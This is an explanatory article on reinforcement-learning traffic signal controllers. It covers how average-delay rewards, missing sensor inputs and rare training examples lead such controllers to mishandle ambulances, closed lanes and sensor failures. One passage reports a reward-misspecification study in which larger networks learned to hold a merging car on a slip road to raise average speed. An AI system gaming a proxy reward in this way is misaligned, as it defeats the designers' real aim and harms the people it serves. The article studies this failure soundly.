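# Rare events in traffic signal control: emergency vehicles and the limits of reward functions

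## How learned signal controllers work and which rare events they meet

Traffic signal control means deciding which streams of traffic at a junction get a green light, in what order and for how long. Engineers have mostly used timing plans worked out in advance, or simple rules that respond to detectors in the road. Researchers have also turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. For a traffic signal, the score usually measures delay, and the resulting controllers often beat the older methods in simulations of everyday traffic. But ambulances, closed lanes and people who cross slowly appear rarely, and a controller can take account of them only if its inputs, its score or the traffic it trained on includes some information about them.

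Most of what researchers know about these controllers comes from simulators. In *The Real Deal* (2022), Chen, Fang and Sadeh reviewed the obstacles to deploying them on real streets and knew of no deployments at the time.

### The junction

An ordinary crossroads has four approaches, and traffic on each can turn left, go straight or turn right. This makes twelve *movements*, each consisting of the traffic that goes from one approach to one exit. Researchers often let right turns run at all times and count only the other eight movements. A *phase* is a set of movements that do not conflict and get a green light together. Northbound and southbound through traffic can share a phase, but northbound and eastbound through traffic would collide. *iLLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a layout of this kind, with eight movements and four phases.

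A controller cannot end a phase until it has shown the *minimum green*, which gives drivers time to react and meets their expectation of being able to go. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, now archived and replaced by a second edition, lists 7 to 15 seconds as typical for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, and 2 to 5 seconds for a left turn. Where pedestrians cross alongside the through traffic and have no button to press, the minimum green must also be long enough for them to cross. A 60-foot crossing takes 15 seconds at 4 feet per second and 20 seconds at 3, plus several seconds at the start for people to step off the kerb.

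Between two phases comes the *clearance interval*, the yellow and all-red time that empties the junction. For a level road the manual's formula is

$$Y + R = \left(t_r + \frac{v}{2a}\right) + \frac{W + L}{v}$$

where $t_r$ is the driver's reaction time (commonly 1 second), $v$ the approach speed, $a$ the braking rate (10 feet per second squared), $W$ the width of the junction and $L$ the length of a vehicle (20 feet). The bracket gives the yellow, which must last long enough for a driver too close to stop to reach the junction before red. The last term gives the all-red, the time that driver needs to get across. At 30 mph and a width of 70 feet the result is 3.2 seconds of yellow and 2.0 of all-red.

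Those five seconds don't help clear any queue, so a controller rewarded only for reducing delay would eliminate them if it could. But FHWA credits well-timed yellows with a 36 to 50% reduction in red-light running. The evidence for all-red time is weaker. A Minnesota study described in the timing manual found fewer crashes for about a year but no lasting difference. The law also limits how much a controller can change these intervals. Wisconsin Department of Transportation's *Highway Traffic Signals* recommends a yellow of 3 to 6 seconds and forbids varying its length from cycle to cycle within one timing plan.

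These limits also restrict how quickly a controller can respond to an ambulance. If the cross street has just turned green, even a controller that reacts instantly must, in normal operation, complete a minimum green of, say, 7 seconds and then the clearance interval, for a total of about 12 seconds.

### Control without learning

*Fixed-time* control repeats a preset sequence of greens, yellows and reds. It needs no detectors, so detector failures don't affect it, and its regularity makes it easy to coordinate neighbouring signals. But it cannot respond to unexpected surges in traffic.

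Under *actuated* control, a vehicle passing over a detector places a call for its phase. Once that phase turns green, the controller keeps it green until the gap between arriving vehicles exceeds a set limit, or until the green reaches its maximum while other vehicles wait. It skips phases that have no calls. The maximum also limits the harm from a broken detector, which normally fails by calling continuously. Its phase then runs to the maximum in every cycle, which wastes time but leaves no vehicle waiting indefinitely.

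*Max-pressure* control replaces such rules with a small calculation. The *pressure* of a movement is the difference between the traffic on the lane that feeds it and the traffic on the lane it empties into, in queue length or density. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, write the choice of the next phase as

$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(i,j) \in M_p} c_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

Here $M_p$ is the set of movements that phase $p$ allows, $w_{ij}$ is the pressure from lane $i$ to lane $j$, and $c_{ij}$ is the *saturation flow*, the rate at which lane $i$ discharges vehicles into lane $j$ on green. Suppose 8 and 6 cars wait on the two north–south through lanes, with one car on each exit lane. On the two east–west through lanes, 10 and 9 cars wait, with 8 and 7 cars on the exit lanes. With equal saturation flows, the north–south phase scores 7 + 5 = 12 and the east–west phase scores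 2 + 2 = 4. North–south gets the green even though its queues are shorter, because the east–west exit lanes are already crowded.

Max-pressure control comes from communication networks. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes how it reached traffic engineering, where it appeals because each junction's signals can be set from current local data, without a central coordinator or a demand forecast. Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that the rule maximises throughput in a model that treats the road network as a set of queues. The proof assumes a separate queue for every approach and unlimited queue capacity, as *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) points out, but a real street between two junctions fills up. If pressure is just the difference between the two queues, it is also the same for 20 cars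 feeding a lane with 18 cars in it as for 3 cars feeding a lane with 1. *Generalized Phase Pressure Control Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) adds a term so that pressure also reflects the absolute amount of traffic. All these versions count an ambulance as one vehicle, like any other.

### One decision of a learned controller

A *learned controller* puts a trained neural network where max-pressure has its formula. In *iLLM-TSC* it makes a decision every five seconds.

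Sensors first supply the *state*, the measurements the controller works from. The state consists of forty numbers, five for each of the junction's eight movements: average speed, the share of lane length that vehicles occupy, queue length in metres, queue length in vehicles, and whether the movement has green. The *policy*, the rule that maps a state to a phase, is a network that turns these numbers into a probability for each of the four phases, one of which becomes the next phase. If the next phase differs from the current one, the simulator inserts a three-second yellow, two seconds shorter than the manual's formula gives for the 70-foot junction above. The chosen phase then runs until the next decision. In training, the simulator also computes a *reward*, a single number that scores the result of each step.

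Other designs use different inputs. *ReasonLight* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes each movement with seven features, including its flow rate, its number of lanes and whether it has already had its minimum green. It feeds the network several past time steps at once so that the network can distinguish a growing queue from a shrinking one. Queue length is the most common input, at 38% in a systematic survey that Chen and colleagues cite, compared with 11% for the current phase and 6% for vehicle speeds. The same survey found that 67% of papers named no specific data source. They took their data from the simulator, which tracks every car's position.

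Controllers also differ in what the policy decides. In most published work it picks the next phase, but in about a third of papers it adjusts a repeating cycle instead. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) keeps the order of phases fixed and sets only the length of each green, which makes it easier to comply with signal regulations. Because the order is fixed, the controller could reach an ambulance's phase sooner only by shortening the phases before it.

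### The reward

The *reward function* is the formula behind the score. A standard choice, and the one in *ReasonLight*, is the negative of average waiting time:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{v} T_v$$

where $N_t$ is the number of vehicles at the junction at step $t$ and $T_v$ is the time that vehicle $v$ has spent waiting so far. Three cars that have waited 10, 20 and 60 seconds give a reward of −30. The minus sign turns less waiting into a higher score.

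Many researchers count stopped vehicles instead, because queues are easier to measure than individual waits:

$$r_t = -\sum_{l} Q_l$$

with $Q_l$ the queue on lane $l$. *CoordLight* (2026), a system for whole networks of signals, sums the queues on the lanes leaving the junction as well as those entering it, which discourages a controller from clearing its own queue by dumping it on the next junction. A reward based on pressure has a similar aim. One common form penalises any imbalance between the two sides of the junction:

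$$r_t = -\left| \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij} \right|$$

Some designers add a penalty for switching, since rapid changes of phase mean more stop-and-go driving and a higher risk of accidents. In its simplest form this subtracts a constant $\kappa$ whenever the phase changes:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{v} T_v - \kappa\, s_t$$

where $s_t$ is 1 if the phase has just changed and 0 otherwise. In the survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 30% of rewards use queue length, 13% use delay and 9% use waiting time. All of these formulas add up or average over everyone present, which is why rare events tend to vanish from them.

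Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, which is the average total of future rewards over many simulated runs, with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm runs the current policy in a simulator, compares the outcome of each choice with a second network's prediction, and makes choices that turned out better than predicted more likely. With *iLLM-TSC*'s discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and five-second steps, a reward five minutes away keeps about 55% of its weight, so the policy can learn to accept a longer queue now for a shorter one later.

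A policy trained this way no longer uses the reward once it controls a real junction. It picks phases from the state alone, so deployment does not correct for anything the designers left out of the reward during training.

### Five kinds of rare event

A *long-tail event* is a situation that is individually rare but matters for safety. The name comes from a chart that ranks situations by frequency, where the many uncommon ones form a long tail. Simulated traffic mostly lacks these events. Of 160 papers in the survey that Chen and colleagues use, three included any vehicles other than private ones, and one included pedestrians.

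It helps to sort these events by the part of the control problem that each one alters.

| Event | What it changes | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle | The objective | One vehicle's passage outranks average delay |
| Slow pedestrian | The constraints: it adds one | No conflicting green until the crossing is empty |
| Closed lane | How traffic responds to green | A long queue that green barely moves |
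| Lost sensor data | What the controller observes | A full lane can look like an empty one |
| Approaching train | The order of steps, now fixed | The tracks clear first, whatever the queues |

A remedy for one kind of rare event may not help with another. Giving an *emergency vehicle* (an ambulance, fire engine or police car on an urgent call) extra weight in the reward is a sensible response to a changed objective, but it doesn't help when a detector stops sending data.

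A signal timed for a walking speed of 4 feet per second allows 20 seconds to cross an 80-foot road. A pedestrian walking at 3 feet per second needs about 27 seconds, and still has 20 feet to go when the time runs out. Reducing delay is still the right aim, but some phases are unsafe for another seven seconds. A controller that decides every five seconds will make at least one decision in that time, and a state made up of queues and speeds doesn't show which phases are dangerous.

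When a lane is closed, correct measurements can still lead to a bad signal decision. Wei and colleagues treat the closure as a drop in the lane's saturation flow, $c_{ij}$, because a blocked lane discharges fewer vehicles per second of green. If nobody lowers $c_{ij}$, max-pressure control keeps multiplying a long queue by the old value and can give green to a lane that cannot use it. An engineer can find and correct that number, but in a learned controller the assumption about how fast a queue drains on green is spread across the network's weights, so there is no single value to change.

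Lost data can be worse than noisy data. In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues model a bad connection by adding random noise to each measurement and, with some probability, replacing it with zero. A zero for queue length means an empty road, but a zero for speed means standing traffic, because they code speed as −1 when a movement has no vehicles. When a whole message is lost, the policy therefore receives a state with stationary cars that take up no space, which it cannot have met in training on perfect data. Under actuated control, by contrast, a broken detector that calls for green continuously keeps its approach served.

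When a train approaches a level crossing, the controller has nothing to optimise, because nearby signals run a special sequence that clears vehicles off the tracks before the train arrives. The signals can then hold a red against turns towards the tracks. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation ranks the vehicles that may interrupt a signal in this order: trains, boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, and finally light rail and buses. The principle is that vehicles that are harder to stop go first, so an ambulance waits for a train however urgent the call.

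### What a minute costs

Doctors have tried to measure the harm from ambulance delay, most thoroughly for cardiac arrest outside hospital. In large registries from Japan, Korea and Sweden, cited in *Longer collapse-to-first-medical-contact interval is independently associated with ROSC in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, each extra minute of response time is associated with 10 to 15% lower odds of surviving with the brain intact. *Police as first reponders improve out-of-hospital cardiac arrest survival* studied 520 patients and found that the odds of survival were about 8% lower for each minute before someone began resuscitation.

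Part of the reason is that the treatment itself works less well the later it is given. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* covers 3,723 patients in an Amsterdam registry whose hearts had gone into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood. The first electric shock ended the fibrillation in 93% of cases when it came within six minutes of the emergency call, and in 75% at longer delays.

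These are associations, and they don't all point the same way. The paper that cites the three national registries found in its own data that a longer wait for first medical contact went with a better chance of restarting the heart, possibly because of which patients the doctors reached late. The absolute survival figures are more doubtful than the estimated changes per minute. *Timing is survival* models four Norwegian municipalities and estimates survival in Bergen at 47.7% with an average response of 10.2 minutes, rising to 51.2% if the call comes a minute sooner. Most Asian and European registries report overall survival below 10%, so the model's starting level looks far too high for cardiac arrests in general, though its decline of about 7% per minute is in line with the other studies.

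If the 10 to 15% decline per minute in the registries is spread evenly within each minute, one 30-second red light lowers a cardiac arrest patient's odds of intact survival by roughly 5 to 8%. Most emergency calls are less sensitive to time, but an ambulance crossing a city passes many signals, and the delays add up.

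## Why a reward based on average delay leaves rare events out

A controller trained on average delay can fail to respond to an ambulance because one vehicle's delay barely changes the average, because the state doesn't show the ambulance, or because training included too few ambulances to learn from. It can mishandle a closed lane because a green light there no longer has its usual effect. Other events are left out because no designer thought of them. Fixing one of these five causes usually leaves the others in place.

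### Averaging

Suppose 40 vehicles are at a junction and one of them is an ambulance. Phase A would release the ambulance and one car, and phase B would release 12 cars. With a decision every five seconds, one step of A saves two vehicles five seconds of waiting each, or 10 vehicle-seconds, while one step of B saves 60. Averaged over all 40 vehicles, A saves 0.25 seconds per vehicle and B saves 1.5, so B still gets the higher reward.

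A designer can reverse the choice by letting the ambulance count as $w$ cars. Phase A then wins if

$$5(w + 1) > 5 \times 12$$

so $w$ must exceed 11. If phase B would release 25 cars, $w$ must exceed 24. The weight needed depends on how busy the other approaches are, so a value that works at noon may fail at rush hour.

This calculation covers a single step. Once B's cars have gone, the controller may well give A the green next, and in light traffic the ambulance loses only a few seconds. An ambulance in the most crowded lane benefits from the controller's preference for long queues. The reward does not distinguish ambulances from other vehicles, and this causes harm when an ambulance arrives on a quiet approach while the others are full. In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues show a policy giving the green to the fuller lanes in this situation.

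The ambulance needs an even larger weight if the reward adds up all the time that vehicles have waited so far, as it does in *ReasonLight*. Ignoring the division for now, suppose that the 13 cars in the example have each waited 30 seconds when the ambulance arrives. If A gets the green, the 12 cars left at B reach 35 seconds each and add 420 to the sum. If B gets it, the car left at A adds 35 and the ambulance adds 5. The weight multiplies only those 5 seconds, so the reward favors A if $5w + 35 > 420$, which means $w > 77$. An ambulance that has just arrived therefore has very little effect on the sum, and its share grows only as it waits.

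Dividing by the number of vehicles present can lower the reward when a vehicle with a short wait leaves. If three cars have waited 10, 20 and 60 seconds and an ambulance has waited 0, the average wait is 22.5 seconds. When the ambulance drives off, the average for the remaining three is 30 seconds. The reward drops from −22.5 to −30, so on that step the formula penalises the right decision to let the ambulance through at once. Later steps can offset this, since a vehicle that stays keeps accumulating waiting time.

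In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Their policy controlled the acceleration of some of the cars, not any signals. The real aim was short journeys with gentle acceleration, but one version rewarded high average speed instead. Small neural networks learned to let the joining car merge. Larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the joining car was stuck.

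That stopped car is in much the same position as an ambulance on a quiet approach. A better learner made the car's position worse, so a larger network or longer training won't fix a faulty reward. The faulty reward and the real aim also looked compatible beforehand, as Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between them in most of their experiments.

They tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks and sorted them into three types. A *misweighted* reward includes the right measures but gives them the wrong weights, like a formula that counts an ambulance as one car. An *ontological* error replaces one measure with another meant to capture the same thing, such as using speed in place of journey time. An error of *scope* measures only part of the system, such as the motorway but not the side streets. One of the four misweighted rewards led to worse results on the real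 aim, as did three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, but they suggest that the common practice of rewarding short queues instead of short waits also deserves scrutiny. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such a reward in *VLMLight*, the negative of average queue length, which an ambulance affects only after it has joined a queue.

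*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) puts the problem in a formula. It concerns AI systems that generate outputs and learn from people's preferences, but the idea is general. The reward is a mixture

$$r = \alpha q + (1 - \alpha) s$$

where $q$ is the quality people want, $s$ is something that merely accompanied quality in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the share of the reward that is on target. Optimisation pushes towards whatever raises $r$, including outputs with high $s$ and low $q$. The paper gives an example in which training on a reward that looked predictive lowers the share of acceptable outputs. For a traffic signal, $q$ might be good service to everyone who uses the junction and $s$ the speed at which large groups of cars clear it. The two agree on an ordinary day and come apart when an ambulance is on the quiet approach.

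### Missing state

Suppose the designer has now settled on a weight, and an ambulance counts as 100 cars in the reward. The policy still chooses from its observations alone. If an ambulance and a delivery van in the same lane produce the same measurements, the policy receives the same input and gives each phase the same probability. Write $o(s)$ for the observation that situation $s$ produces. Then

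$$o(s_1) = o(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid o(s_1)) = \pi(a \mid o(s_2)) \quad \text{for every phase } a$$

The reward does not appear in this statement, so no change to the reward can get round it.

The policy in *VLMLight* receives the same seven features for each movement that Pang and colleagues use in *ReasonLight*. With 12 movements and five time steps, that makes 420 numbers, none of which identifies a vehicle's type.

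The extra weight does have some effect on such a policy, but the wrong one. Training averages over all the situations that look alike. If one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, an unidentified vehicle is worth

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 \approx 1.1 \text{ cars}$$

If ambulances are equally common on every approach, every vehicle gains the same 10% and the best policy stays the same. If they are more common on one approach, that approach gets a little more green time all day, whether or not an ambulance is there.

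Real emergency traffic can be lopsided in this way. *Analysis of the Characteristics of Emergency Vehicle Operations in the Washington D.C. Region* examined requests for *preemption*, a signal mode that interrupts normal operation for a train or an emergency vehicle, at six junctions on U.S. Route 1 in the summer of 2002. A fire station stood between the third and fourth junctions, and most requests on each side of it came from vehicles heading away from it. A controller trained there with a reward that weighted emergency vehicles heavily, but with no way to detect them, would learn to favour the lanes leading away from the station.

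An ambulance may affect ordinary traffic measurements because other drivers slow down or pull over, so a policy that receives several past time steps might learn to recognise the pattern. Teng, Kwigizile and colleagues (2010) found effects of this kind in Las Vegas in *The Impacts of Emergency Vehicle Signal Preemption on Urban Traffic Speed*. They used location data from vans that carry disabled and elderly passengers to compare speeds on 978 stretches of road with and without a preemption nearby. Speeds varied more during preemption, and average speed was lower both in the emergency vehicle's direction and on crossing streets.

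But those measurements cover the minutes after a signal had already responded, so they don't show that a controller could detect the vehicle in time to help it. Training is also a problem. Teng and colleagues point out that traffic simulators may not reproduce how drivers make room or how emergency vehicles use the opposite lanes. A policy trained in a simulator without this behaviour has no examples of the pattern it would need to recognise.

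The direct fix is to add an input for each approach that is 1 when an emergency vehicle is coming and 0 otherwise. FHWA describes two systems that could supply it, transmitters on emergency vehicles and, more recently, systems that combine satellite positions with dispatch records. The input would do little on its own, because training would not teach a policy to favor an ambulance if serving it earned the same reward as serving a van. A controller that learns priority from its reward therefore needs both the input and a reward that gives emergency vehicles more weight.

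### Rarity

Even with a suitable reward and state, the policy must meet ambulances in training to learn what to do about them. Training adjusts the network after each batch of decisions, and a batch in *ReasonLight* covers 512 steps, about 43 minutes at five seconds a step. Suppose, for illustration, that an ambulance arrives once per 1,000 steps on average. The chance that a batch contains none is

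$$0.999^{512} \approx 0.60$$

About 60% of batches would then contain no information about ambulances. Training on these batches adjusts the network only for ordinary traffic and can overwrite part of what it learned from the last ambulance.

Preemption records give an idea of the real rates. The Route 1 junctions averaged between 5.7 and 11.6 requests a day over 53 days. Teng and colleagues cite a report that some Las Vegas signals had as many as 400 preemptions in a week. In the logs they examined, 506 of 919 signals had at least one. The table converts these rates into five-second steps, assuming that arrivals are independent.

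| Setting | Rate | One per how many steps | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, busiest signals | 400 a week | 302 | 18% |
| Illustration | – | 1,000 | 60% |
| Route 1, busiest junction | 11.6 a day | 1,490 | 71% |
| Route 1, quietest junction | 5.7 a day | 3,030 | 84% |
| Route 1, morning peak | One in 3 to 6 hours | 2,160–4,320 | 79–89% |

The illustrative rate is therefore higher than the actual rate at most junctions. Arrivals also cluster, partly because some emergency vehicles travel together (27% of the groups on Route 1 had more than one vehicle), so the real share of empty batches is probably somewhat higher. Requests were rarest in the morning peak, one of the times when heavy cross traffic makes priority most valuable.

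A short recording makes the problem worse. Wang and colleagues trained the policy in *VLMLight* on 20 minutes of traffic from each junction. At the Route 1 rates, a 20-minute recording has only an 8 to 15% chance of including an emergency vehicle. If it doesn't include one, replaying it during training won't expose the policy to one.

Reinforcement learning researchers recognised this difficulty well before anyone applied large neural networks to traffic signals. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, considered events that happen regardless of what the learning system does, such as a broken network cable or a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. An ambulance's arrival fits this description, since no choice of phase causes it. They split the chance of moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ after action $a$ into two parts:

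$$p(s' \mid s, a) = (1 - \varepsilon)\, f(s' \mid s, a) + \varepsilon\, g(s' \mid s)$$

Here $f$ describes ordinary operation, $g$ describes what happens when the rare event strikes, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability of the event.

One remedy is to raise the event's probability $\varepsilon$ in the simulator to a larger value $\hat\varepsilon$, then correct for the change by weighting each step. Steps with the event get the weight $\varepsilon / \hat\varepsilon$, and ordinary steps get $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\hat\varepsilon)$. If the real rate is 1 in 1,000 and the simulator uses 1 in 10, a batch of 512 steps contains about 51 ambulances. Each of those steps has a weight of 0.01, and each ordinary step has a weight of 1.11. The estimates are still correct on average, and they vary less because they use more examples of the event. The method also adjusts $\hat\varepsilon$ as it runs, so that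 the event appears in proportion to its effect on the result.

In a test with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Frank and colleagues gave the conventional method 2,300 steps for every step of their own method, enough for a 90% chance of seeing the event. Their method was still more accurate. They then tried it on a simulated telecommunications network of ten cities, where each link failed about once in four years. The method raised the failure rate to about once in 54 days and quickly settled on an estimate that the conventional method reached much later.

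For signal control, this work is limited because it evaluates a fixed policy without improving it and assumes that the true rate of rare events is known. Later researchers extended the idea to control. Ciosek and Whiteson (2016) developed a method that improves a policy while learning which rare events to oversample, and they proved that it converges to a policy that no small change can improve. *FIRE* (2022) applies similar corrections to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, to prepare for failures of servers near mobile users. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* examines temporal difference learning, which updates each prediction from the next one. It shows that, for systems with a finite number of states, this method reaches a given relative accuracy with far less data than averaging complete runs. None of these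 results concerns traffic signals, and the last does not cover neural networks.

Oversampling a rare event helps only if the event substantially changes the value of a policy. Frank and colleagues include this condition in their definition of a rare event, along with the requirement that the event be outside the system's control. If the reward counts an ambulance as one car, its arrival barely changes the policy's value and so doesn't meet the definition. A simulator could then send an ambulance every minute without teaching the controller to give it priority.

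Whether oversampling needs correcting depends on whether the state shows that an ambulance is present. If it does, the policy can learn separate responses for when an ambulance is there and when it is not, so oversampling mostly gives it more training on the first. Without that input, uncorrected oversampling raises the value of every unidentified vehicle on the ambulance's usual approach and worsens the permanent bias towards that approach.

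### Changed dynamics

At a closed lane, the reward can be exactly right and the queue measurements accurate, and the controller can still choose badly. The value of choosing phase $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ the value of the situation that follows and $P$ the probability of reaching it. An ambulance changes what $r$ ought to be, whereas a closed lane changes $P$.

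Suppose 15 cars wait on a blocked approach and 6 on an open one. In training, giving green to the longer queue usually led to a higher reward, so the policy gives green to the blocked approach. No car leaves the blocked approach, and the 6 cars on the open one wait five more seconds. Meanwhile, another car joins the blocked queue, which makes the policy favor that approach even more at the next decision.

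In *ReasonLight*, Pang and colleagues created this situation by closing one approach of a simulated Hong Kong junction for 50 seconds, so its cars could not leave even on green. They attribute the learned controller's poor decisions there to its lack of camera images. They say it could detect the queue but not the barrier causing it.

Some of the failure at closed lanes may instead come from a shortage of training examples. The controller's inputs include each movement's flow, its occupancy and whether it has green, over several time steps. A movement with green, a full lane and no flow is a fairly clear sign that something is stopping the cars. A full exit road produces the same pattern, but in both cases the controller should serve another phase. The policy trained only on routine traffic, so it had no chance to learn this. Designers can supply the missing examples by closing lanes in a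 simulator as often as they like. A camera still has one clear advantage, because it can show the barrier before the controller wastes any green time on the closed lane.

Increasing the penalty for long waits, a natural response when one approach seems neglected, would do harm here. The cars that wait longest are behind the barrier, so the penalty would give more green time to a lane where cars cannot move. It would help to give the controller information about how many cars a phase can release, or to train it on phases that release none.

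### Events that nobody listed

All the repairs so far assume that the designer knows which event to prepare for. In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues argue that rare but critical situations are hard to cover fully in a reward. One reason is that the five kinds of event described earlier can occur together in 26 ways, from an ambulance at a closed lane to a train approaching while a slow pedestrian is crossing and the detectors are down. A reward with a separate term for each event implies a trade-off in all 26 cases, but the designer may not have checked that each trade-off is sensible.

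Even a familiar event has variations that a designer can miss. The signals on Route 1 denied 1 to 2% of requests, mostly because another emergency vehicle's request came first, and in a few cases probably because pedestrians had the walk signal. Teng and colleagues describe emergency drivers in Las Vegas who, when stuck in traffic, cross the median and continue in the opposite lanes. A controller that detects ambulances only in the normal approach lanes would miss an ambulance that did this.

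*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes such omissions to how people write rewards. A designer chooses a formula that they expect to produce the desired behaviour. The system may behave differently because the designer has mistaken beliefs about it or cannot work out all the consequences of the formula. The paper uses these possible mistakes to generate questions for the designer, whose answers help to recover what they intended. For a signal, a useful question might be whether an ambulance should still get priority if a pedestrian is halfway across its path. Such questions can uncover requirements that the designer holds but forgot to write down. They help less with situations that the designer has not considered and the model of the junction leaves out.

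Another approach is to check a policy for problems after training. Pan and colleagues proposed a test in which a detector compares a policy with a trusted policy of moderate quality to detect whether its behaviour has gone wrong. A traffic engineer could use an older signal plan as the trusted policy. But the older plan may also make no allowance for an ambulance, in which case both policies would handle it the same way and the detector would not flag the problem.

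Something outside the reward has to assess unlisted events as they arise. This could be a person in a control room or a model with enough general knowledge to recognise an unfamiliar scene.

### Whether a finite weight can express strict priority

Suppose a city wants an ambulance to go first no matter how many cars are waiting, within safe signal timing limits. One argument holds that no reward of the kind discussed here can express this rule, because a queue of more than $W$ cars outweighs the ambulance whatever finite weight $W$ the designer gives it.

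The argument fails because a junction has finite room, so queues cannot grow without limit. Twelve entry lanes of 200 metres, at 7.5 metres per car, hold 320 cars. No phase can release more than that in one step, so an emergency vehicle with a weight above 320 always counts for more than the cars released in a comparison of single steps.

A learned controller also considers later steps, so the weight must cover the future delay that priority might cause. An upper limit is easy to find. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost that recurs at every step for ever adds up to 100 times its single-step value. If giving way to the ambulance somehow left all 320 cars standing for ever, the discounted cost would be

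$$320 \times 5 \times 100 = 160{,}000 \text{ vehicle-seconds}$$

Making the ambulance wait one more step costs $5W$. Any weight above 32,000 therefore guarantees priority, even under this absurd assumption.

A realistic figure is much lower. FHWA reports that an average preemption lasts 25 seconds and that its effects on side streets usually clear within one signal cycle. If a preemption holds up 100 cars for the whole 25 seconds, it adds 2,500 vehicle-seconds of delay. With a weight of 500, saving an ambulance five seconds is enough to offset that delay. An ordinary weighted reward can therefore produce strict priority, or something very close to it.

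The trouble with a large weight starts when the controller isn't sure that the ambulance is real. Suppose a detector reports an ambulance, with no other vehicle on its approach, and the report is correct with probability $q$. The other phase would release $n$ cars. Priority maximises the expected reward for that step if

$$qW + (1 - q) > n, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > \frac{n - 1}{W - 1}$$

With 12 cars on the other side and a weight of 24, the controller should interrupt traffic only if the report has at least about a 48% chance of being right. With a weight of 500, a 2.2% chance is enough, and with a weight of 32,000, a chance of one in 2,900 is enough.

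One false alarm adds little to average delay, for the same reason that one real preemption does, but many can add a lot. A detector that wrongly reports an ambulance in 1% of five-second steps produces about 173 false alarms a day, or 15 for every real request at the busiest Route 1 junction. At 25 seconds each, they would take up 72 minutes of signal time. They would also come close together, leaving the signal less time to return to its normal plan. Teng and colleagues review a simulation in which a single preemption had minimal effect on overall delay but several in quick succession had a severe effect, though another simulation found significant delays from just one.

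Large weights also make training less stable. In the telecommunications task, where penalties reached ten million, Frank and colleagues had to start with a learning rate of $2^{-15}$, about 0.00003, to keep one bad outcome from distorting the estimates. The second network in *ReasonLight*, which predicts future rewards, learns by reducing squared errors. An error 500 times the usual size counts 250,000 times as much, so a single ambulance can dominate a batch of otherwise ordinary traffic.

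A large weight does not help the controller choose between emergency vehicles approaching on conflicting roads. If there is one on each road and each counts as 500 cars, the weights cancel and the number of ordinary cars behind them decides which goes first. Two fire engines travelling together outweigh a single ambulance by 500 cars, even if the ambulance carries a patient in cardiac arrest and the fire engines are answering a routine alarm. The designer could set the weights by urgency, but the controller would then need data on the urgency of each call, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give a cardiac arrest relative to a fire alarm.

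Wang and colleagues describe the trade-off between emergency and ordinary traffic as an open problem for learned controllers. In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues attribute longer waits for ordinary traffic under EMVLight, a controller that includes emergency vehicles in its reward, to the difficulty of balancing the reward's weights on the two kinds of traffic. A rule outside the reward could give an ambulance a green light without any such weight. The rule would still depend on the detector and need a way to decide which vehicle goes first when two emergency vehicles arrive together.

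## What learned controllers do when a rare event occurs

If the reasoning so far is right, a controller without information about an ambulance will treat it as a car, and a closed lane will mislead the controller. Published results can test both predictions, because researchers who propose a new method usually run ordinary learned controllers as baselines. Since 2025, separate studies have also examined crashes, unfamiliar demand and failing sensors.

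### Emergency vehicles

In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues ran several existing controllers at one junction and measured waits separately for ordinary and emergency vehicles. SARL-TSC, a learned controller that uses recent history to cope with faulty data, gave ordinary vehicles the shortest average wait, 14.3 seconds, but emergency vehicles waited 31.0 seconds. Under ADLight, another learned controller, ordinary vehicles waited longer, 18.6 seconds, but emergency vehicles waited 17.0 seconds.

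Emergency vehicles waited 16.7 seconds longer than ordinary vehicles under SARL-TSC. This gap is more likely due to where and when the emergency vehicles happened to arrive than to the controller delaying them for the sake of overall efficiency, especially as there were probably very few of them. The fixed-time baseline in the same test had a slightly larger gap of 17.9 seconds (40.5 seconds for emergency vehicles and 22.6 for ordinary ones), even though it gave every phase 25 seconds whatever the traffic and so could not favour busy approaches over quiet ones.

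When a controller treats ambulances exactly like cars, an ambulance's wait can depend heavily on which approach it uses. In a made-up example, 80% of cars use busy approaches and wait 10 seconds on average, while 20% use quiet ones and wait 35, so the overall average is 15 seconds. An ambulance on a quiet approach would wait more than twice the overall average, and one on a busy approach would wait a third less than that average.

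*VLMLight* reports the opposite pattern to SARL-TSC's. Under most of its learned baselines, emergency vehicles waited about half as long as traffic in general at junctions in Songdo (South Korea) and Yau Ma Tei (Hong Kong). *ReasonLight* used the Yau Ma Tei junction again and one in Massy, France, and its own learned controller made emergency vehicles wait slightly longer than other traffic. None of the controllers in the table has any information about emergency vehicles.

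| Test | Controller | General traffic (s) | Emergency vehicles (s) | Ratio |
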